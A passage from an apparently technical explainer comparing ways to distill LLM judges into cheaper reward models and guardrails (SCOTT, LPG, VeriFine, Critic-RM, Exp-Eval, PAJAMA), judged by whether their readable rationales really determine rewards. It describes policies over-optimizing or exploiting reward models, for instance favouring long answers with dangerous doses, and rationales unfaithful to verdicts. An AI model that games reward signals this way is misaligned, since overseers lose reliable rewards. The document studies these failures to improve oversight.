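| No expert feedback | 8% of the gain | 39% |
| Rubrics in its prompt, based on the critiques | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the full critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

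Fine-tuning also worked for stories when the weaker model learned from the critiques without seeing the expert's scores. It recovered about 80 percent of the gain, so the critiques seem to have contained most of what the model needed.

All the reward models in the table write an assessment before giving a score. For the story task, Ye and Benton also trained a scalar model on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as the version that recovered the full gain. After every update, the scalar model agreed much better with the expert on the policy's current answers, but the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps. The model trained on full critiques lasted through intervals of 800 steps.

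That comparison doesn't isolate the value of the critiques, because the scalar model both learned from less information and couldn't write anything before scoring. Either difference could explain its weakness. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model's critiques may be more consistent than those of human experts.

The result suggests that a company with a scalar student can use new verdicts to make the student agree with the judge again, but perhaps only briefly. The company would have to keep sampling after each repair. It would also need to save copies of the policy during training, because Ye and Benton found that the damage was difficult to reverse once a policy had over-optimized.

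## Students that keep part of the explanation

The company could also replace its scalar student with a model that gives people something to read alongside each reward. Several designs do this, keeping different amounts of the judge's explanation. They can all be tested the same way, by changing the readable part while keeping the answer fixed and checking whether the reward changes. If it doesn't, the reward doesn't depend on the readable part.

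### Rationales used only in training

A student can learn from the judge's rationales without ever showing one to a reader. The developers add a second term to the loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × scoring loss + λ × word-prediction loss on the judge's rationale

The number λ sets the balance between the two tasks. Both tasks use most of the same weights, so training the student to write about doses may change the features it uses for scoring. RM-Distiller's language training relies on the same idea, though its student is trained on the judge's answers instead of the judge's critiques. After training, the developers can switch off the writing, and the student then takes no more compute to run than any other scalar model.

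The company could ask such a student to write a rationale for the reward of 3.1, but the text would come from a separate output, so changing every word of it wouldn't change the reward. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that when a model learns rationales as a side task, or writes them after its answer, the rationales don't affect the decision.

*Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how far rationales and answers can diverge. ChatGPT wrote step-by-step reasoning for difficult, mostly multiple-choice questions, and students with 7 billion parameters learned from it. The students were solving problems rather than judging other models' answers.

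The measure, called LAS, uses another language model as a simulator that tries to predict the student's answer, whether or not that answer is correct:

LAS = simulator's accuracy with the question and the rationale − simulator's accuracy with the question alone

If the simulator predicts 40 percent of the student's answers from the questions alone and 76 percent when it can also read the rationales, the LAS is 36. Dai and colleagues used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as simulators and averaged the results.

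| Model | What the student learned to do | Average LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 38.7 |
| CasCoD, the method of Dai and colleagues | Write the reasoning, then answer from the question and the reasoning, as two linked steps | 36.2 |
| Standard distillation | Write the reasoning and the answer as one text | 35.3 |
| SCOTT | Write the reasoning and the answer, with extra training to follow the reasoning | 32.8 |
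| MT-CoT | Write the reasoning and the answer, and also practise giving the answer alone | 31.0 |
| Step-by-step | Write the reasoning and give the answer as separate tasks | 3.25 |

With GPT-4 as the simulator, the student that learned separate tasks scored −0.1, so its rationales didn't help predict its answers. It was also less accurate than a student trained on the answers alone, answering 42.4 percent of held-out questions correctly compared with 51.5 percent.

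A high LAS shows that rationales and answers match, but not that one produced the other. A judge that always prefers the longer answer and always writes that it is more accurate would score high, because the simulator could read the verdict from the rationale. A score near zero is stronger evidence against a causal link than a high score is for one, because a rationale that produced the answer would usually help a reader predict it.

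### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models reason before giving a verdict without writing the reasoning down. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) presents a guardrail, a model that screens an assistant's conversations for violations of written guidelines. The deployer supplies the guidelines with each request, so changing them doesn't require retraining.

A large teacher first writes training examples in three stages: what the user really wants, which guidelines apply, and the verdict. The student keeps only the last stage as text. It replaces the first two with about ten *latent tokens*. A language model normally turns its hidden state into a word and then reads that word back as its next input. With latent tokens, it skips the word:

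next input = learned projection of the current hidden state

Training pulls the student's hidden states toward those of a teacher that writes out every stage, and requires the student to reconstruct a short summary of each stage from the latent tokens. Matching the hidden states where the verdict begins matters most, since removing that match lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points. The finished 4-billion-parameter model averaged 84.5 percent accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than a model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning.

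A person can read the verdict, which is either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the broken guidelines. If it lists guideline 7, they can look that guideline up and argue that it doesn't apply. But the analysis of the user's intent no longer exists as text. Training teaches the model to reconstruct summaries, so a developer might be able to print one, but it would be a separate output, and its connection to the verdict would need testing.

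The guideline numbers need testing too. The model writes "unsafe" before it writes any number, so the number can't have caused that word, although the same hidden states may have produced both. A direct test is to delete only the guideline that the conversation breaks and check whether the verdict changes to "safe". Li and colleagues ran this test on existing models. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply supplied guidelines, did so in only 36 percent. It also lost 7.4 points of accuracy when the researchers shuffled the guidelines. A guardrail can evidently be given the guidelines and still base many of its verdicts on something else.

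LPG is a safety classifier, but the same approach could work for a reward model that reads guidelines. The company could then delete the rule about kidney disease and see whether the reward for an answer changed.

### Sub-scores and a fixed formula

A student can also predict the judge's sub-scores and leave the final calculation to a formula. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, describe VeriFine, a system developed largely at NVIDIA for training models that drive cars and steer robots. The driving policy receives camera images, writes its reasoning and plans a path. The judge is Claude Opus 5 with a detailed rubric, and it marks five items as 1 or 0:

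- whether the action follows the driving instruction
- whether the action is safe
- whether the reasoning is grounded in what the cameras show
- whether it covers everything in the scene that matters
- whether it correctly explains how the scene leads to the action

The marks then go into a fixed formula:

action = (follows + safe) / 2, or 0 if the action doesn't follow the instruction

reasoning = (grounded + complete + causal) / 3

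reward = 0.6 × action + 0.4 × reasoning

The student has 2 billion parameters and learned from 35,000 examples marked by the judge. It predicts all five marks in one pass. The loss compares each prediction with the judge's mark and gives the five items equal weight. The loss doesn't include the overall score, which the formula calculates afterwards.

The student takes 0.07 seconds per answer and the judge takes 20.92 seconds, about 300 times as long. Some of the difference arises because the student ran on a local processor and the judge ran through a remote service. The student's rewards had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores, and the judge's had 0.85. Neither figure measures the student's fidelity to the judge, because two sets of scores with those correlations to a third could have any correlation with each other from about 0.40 to nearly 1.

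Zhou, Luo and colleagues also trained versions of the student with other outputs.

| Output of the student | Correlation with human scores | Average error, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, then a score | 0.76 | 0.16 | 2.40 |
| A score written as text | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Overall score in one pass | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Five sub-scores in one pass | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

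Predicting sub-scores was as fast as predicting the overall score and about as accurate. The researchers chose sub-scores because they make the basis of each judgment easier to interpret.

The sub-scores pass the test, since readers can calculate how much changing one changes the reward. They can also dispute the formula without running a model. Suppose a car follows its instruction but does something unsafe, and its reasoning earns full marks. Its reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 for a car that follows its instruction safely but earns no marks for reasoning. Zhou, Luo and colleagues deliberately keep credit for understanding the scene, to separate it from a bad choice of action. Their formula for robot navigation, however, gives every unsafe movement a reward of zero, and a safety engineer might reasonably want the same rule for cars.

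The formula explains only the last step, because each sub-score still comes from a network as opaque as the company's present student. Suppose the company trains a student with one output for a correct dose and another for a clear explanation. The dose output could learn to respond to length, just as the scalar student could, and would then give the new 310-word answer a high mark for its dose because it is long. The company would have a precise breakdown of the reward with one part mislabeled, which could mislead a reader more than a single score of 3.1.

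Sub-scores make the edit test more informative. When the company changes only the dose, the dose output should fall and the clarity output should hardly move. If cutting 150 words lowers the dose output just as much, that output is mislabeled.

The labels don't prevent staleness either. VeriFine's student from the first round of training correlated at 0.72 with human scores on mostly ordinary driving scenes, but at 0.07 on difficult scenes produced by an improved policy, such as pedestrians entering the car's lane. It still returned five labelled marks for each of those answers. When the researchers used it to train a policy on randomly chosen scenes, the policy's reasoning score fell from 60.6 to 58.7 out of 100. Human experts then helped revise the judge's rubric, and the next student's correlation on the difficult scenes was 0.74.

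### Critiques that feed into a score

A reward model can also read a written critique of the answer before it returns a number:

reward = r(prompt, answer, critique)

Three designs from 2024 and 2025 get the critique in different ways. In SynRM, a teacher writes it, both for the training data and for every new answer. CLoud, short for "critique-out-loud", trains the reward model to write its own critiques by imitating a teacher's. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Critic-RM, which does not use a stronger teacher. A model writes several critiques of each training answer and gives each critique a provisional score for the answer. The researchers keep the critiques whose scores agree with human preferences. Training focuses first on writing critiques, then gradually shifts to predicting the reward from the answer and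 the critique.

All three need a model to write a critique of every new answer, which brings back much of the computation that distillation was meant to remove. SynRM needs the teacher to write the critiques, so it saves little or no computation over querying the judge directly. CLoud and Critic-RM save computation only if the model that writes the critiques is smaller than the judge.

The effect on accuracy varies. Yu and colleagues report that Critic-RM was 3.7 to 7.3 percent more accurate than standard reward models and judges. Its critiques also helped models correct flawed reasoning, which raised the models' accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 percent. The critiques therefore contained information that another model could use.

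The RM-Distiller experiments were less favourable to self-written critiques. Zhou and colleagues trained CLoud and SynRM as baselines, using the same 3-billion-parameter model and prompts as for their own student. The table gives the percentage of pairs each student ranked correctly.

| Student | RewardBench, GPT-4o as judge | RM-Bench hard pairs, GPT-4o as judge | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B as judge | RM-Bench hard pairs, Qwen3-14B as judge |
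|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain student | 70.3 | 13.6 | 71.8 | 19.8 |
| CLoud | 64.2 | 18.9 | 68.1 | 20.3 |
| SynRM | 75.4 | 25.1 | 78.0 | 20.0 |
| RM-Distiller | 79.5 | 32.2 | 80.2 | 34.6 |

On RewardBench, CLoud did worse than a student that learned only which answer had won, and SynRM did better. The order was the same when the researchers used the dataset's original answers and labels. The most likely reason is that SynRM uses critiques written by GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B, while CLoud's 3-billion-parameter model writes its own. VeriFine's small student was also less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, and so was the small image-scoring student that Jin and colleagues trained to reason. Having a small student write critiques may therefore reduce its accuracy as well as take more computing time.

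In these designs, the scorer takes both the critique and the answer as input, so the critique could determine the reward but may have little effect on it. The scorer could reward the 310-word answer for its length without using the critique's sensible paragraph about the dose. The company can check whether the critique affects the reward by replacing that paragraph with one that describes the dose as dangerous and scoring the same answer again.

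SCOTT includes a training method meant to make a model follow its rationale. The teacher writes a rationale for a wrong answer, and the student learns to give that wrong answer whenever it receives that rationale. The student can no longer determine the answer from the question alone, so it has to use the rationale. For the company, this would mean asking the judge to argue that the answer with the wrong dose is better, then training the student to agree whenever it reads that argument. A special keyword marks these examples so that the student doesn't learn false facts from them.

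On four sets of questions, this training made the students' rationales better predictors of their answers, with little loss of accuracy. In a later comparison by Dai and colleagues, however, SCOTT's LAS was slightly lower than that of standard distillation, and its accuracy on held-out questions was 42.4 percent, compared with 54.2 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that larger students were more accurate but more likely to give answers inconsistent with their rationales.

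### Rewarding an explanation for being useful

*Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, 2026) presents Exp-Eval, a system of two small models. An explainer assesses an answer on several criteria, writing a short comment and a score for each. A rating model reads the answer and these comments and predicts the rating a person would give. The training aims directly at making the comments useful to the rating model, which imitating a teacher's critiques doesn't guarantee.

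Both models first learn from explanations written by GPT-OSS-120B. The explainer then goes through reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how probable its explanation makes the true human rating:

reward for an explanation = log P(human rating | prompt, answer, explanation)

If the rating model gives the true rating a probability of 0.5 with one explanation and 0.25 with another, the rewards are −0.69 and −1.39, and the explainer learns to write more like the first. In practice, the researchers passed the reward through a sigmoid to keep it within bounds.

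The table shows how closely several models' ratings followed human ratings, measured by rank correlation. All except the teacher have 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy of summaries | Harmful instructions | Book recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.199 |
| Rating without an explanation | 0.246 | 0.672 | 0.286 |
| Exp-Eval, explanations learned by imitation | 0.464 | 0.665 | 0.251 |
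| Exp-Eval, after reinforcement learning | 0.480 | 0.709 | 0.346 |

Learning explanations by imitation greatly improved performance on summaries but slightly hurt it on the other two tasks. After reinforcement learning, Exp-Eval did best on all three. Size still mattered, since a 2-billion-parameter version reached only 0.143 on summaries.

Improving the explanations improved the ratings, which is good evidence that the explanations affect the ratings but doesn't show that the explanations are true. The training rewards any text that helps the rating model predict the human rating. If people tend to rate long answers highly, the explainer could learn to praise the dose in long answers, and the rating model could learn to treat that praise as a sign of length.

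Ghari and colleagues used a different language model, Qwen-3-VL-32B, to check whether the explanations were useful to a reader. It accepted 98.2 percent of the explanations for summaries, 84.6 percent for harmful instructions and 99.9 percent for books. The check was lenient, since the model still accepted 84.6 percent of the book explanations after the researchers replaced the comments on two criteria with generic text. It also had no access to the rating model, so it could judge only whether an explanation was relevant and specific. No human checked its decisions.

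The reported ratings are also averaged over eight explanations per answer. Averaging makes them more stable, but it requires eight times as much writing, and no single explanation accounts for the average.

### Judges written as programs

The most readable design replaces the judge with code. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, ask a language model to write the rules it would use to assess answers as short Python programs. Their system, PAJAMA, works in five steps:

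1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 candidate programs, guided by ten rubrics. Each program takes a question and an answer and returns a score.
2. The system rescales every program's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each pair of answers, a program votes for the one with the higher score, or abstains if the two scores are too close.
4. The researchers test the programs on 500 labelled pairs and keep the best ones, fewer than twenty per dataset.
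5. A statistical model estimates how reliable each program is from how often it agrees with the others, and combines their votes into a verdict.

Across five datasets, the programs chose the right answer 78.1 percent of the time, matching a judge with 13 billion parameters while handling about 47 times as many pairs per second. GPT-5 with extended reasoning reached 85.7 percent.

When the company uses such programs directly, the readable part completely determines the verdict. Anyone can trace a vote to a line of code, edit the line and run the program again. Readers can also spot mislabelling that would be hidden in a neural sub-score. One of the published programs is labelled as a measure of logical coherence, but it partly works by comparing the words used in different parts of the answer, so an answer that repeats its vocabulary may score well without being logical. Someone reading the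 code could predict that a policy trained on the score might learn to repeat itself.

The language model writes rules that it might apply, and the researchers select programs by how well they agree with the labels, so the programs are not a record of how a judge reaches its verdicts. Someone would also have to give the program a table of limits before it could check a medicine's daily limit.

Huang and colleagues also trained a reward model on the programs' labels. On RewardBench it beat one trained on labels from a commercial language model, and the programs' labels cost only 1 to 2% as much. But this reward model is an ordinary student, so the code, like the judge's log, explains the labels and not the student's scores.

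One advantage of the programs over a judge's log is that they take little enough compute to run on every new answer. The company could therefore measure exactly how often the student and its teacher disagreed over the whole run, instead of estimating it from a small sample.

### Two-speed systems

A system can also keep the judge's full written rationale for some answers and use a quick scalar score for the rest, as the Fast-Slow Thinking reward models of Wu and colleagues do. Such a system needs a rule for deciding which answers get a rationale.

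PAJAMA can use the programs' own votes to decide which pairs to send to a language model. It sends a pair if the programs disagree strongly or if the combined probability is close to 0.5, and uses the programs' verdicts for the rest. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the combination was 5.0 points more accurate than the judge alone and 2.9 times as fast. With two smaller judges, the gains were 2.8 and 2.6 points, at 2.6 and 2.2 times the speed. Choosing pairs by either signal worked better than choosing those with the longest questions or answers.

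Exp-Eval instead calls its teacher at random. The probability of a call rises if ratings that include the teacher's have been more accurate than the small models' ratings alone, as measured against occasional human ratings. With the researchers' settings, the probability stays between 5 and 95 percent, and it doesn't depend on the answer being rated.

The rule for calling the judge affects which rewards anyone can explain. Sending only uncertain cases to the judge saves the most computing time for a given gain in accuracy, but it leaves confident mistakes without a rationale. If the company's student confidently gives a high reward to a long answer that contains a dangerous dose, that answer never reaches the judge. A policy that learns to exploit the student will produce more and more answers like it. Calling the judge at random would catch some of them and also provide the audit sample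 described earlier. The company could combine the two rules by sending the judge every uncertain answer and a small random share of the others.

Routing in reinforcement learning also requires the judge and the student to score on the same scale. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so if the judge scores one and the student scores the others on a different scale, an answer could gain or lose reward merely because of which model scored it.

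When the judge supplies the reward, its rationale explains that reward as well as the judge's rationales ever do. The other answers have only a score.

The table lists the designs roughly in order of how much a person can read.

| Design | Cost of scoring an answer | What a person can read | Does it determine the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales in training only | One pass | Nothing, or a rationale from a separate output | No |
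| Hidden reasoning, as in LPG | About ten latent tokens and a short verdict | The verdict and the numbers of the broken guidelines | The verdict does; the numbers come after it |
| Sub-scores, as in VeriFine | One pass | Each sub-score and the formula | Yes, but nothing explains the sub-scores |
| Teacher's critique, as in SynRM | A critique from the teacher and one pass | The critique | Partly, because the scorer also reads the answer |
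| Student's own critique, as in CLoud and Critic-RM | A critique from the student | The critique | Partly, for the same reason |
| Explanations trained to be useful, as in Exp-Eval | Eight short explanations from a small model | Comments and scores for each criterion | Partly; the ratings improve with them, but they may not be true |
| Reward model trained on programs' verdicts | One pass | The programs that produced the labels | No |
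| Programs used directly, as in PAJAMA | A few short programs, with no language model | All of the code, the votes and their weights | Yes |
| Two-speed system | A cheap score for most answers, a judgment for the rest | The judge's rationale, for the answers it reads | Only for those answers, and only as far as the rationale is faithful |
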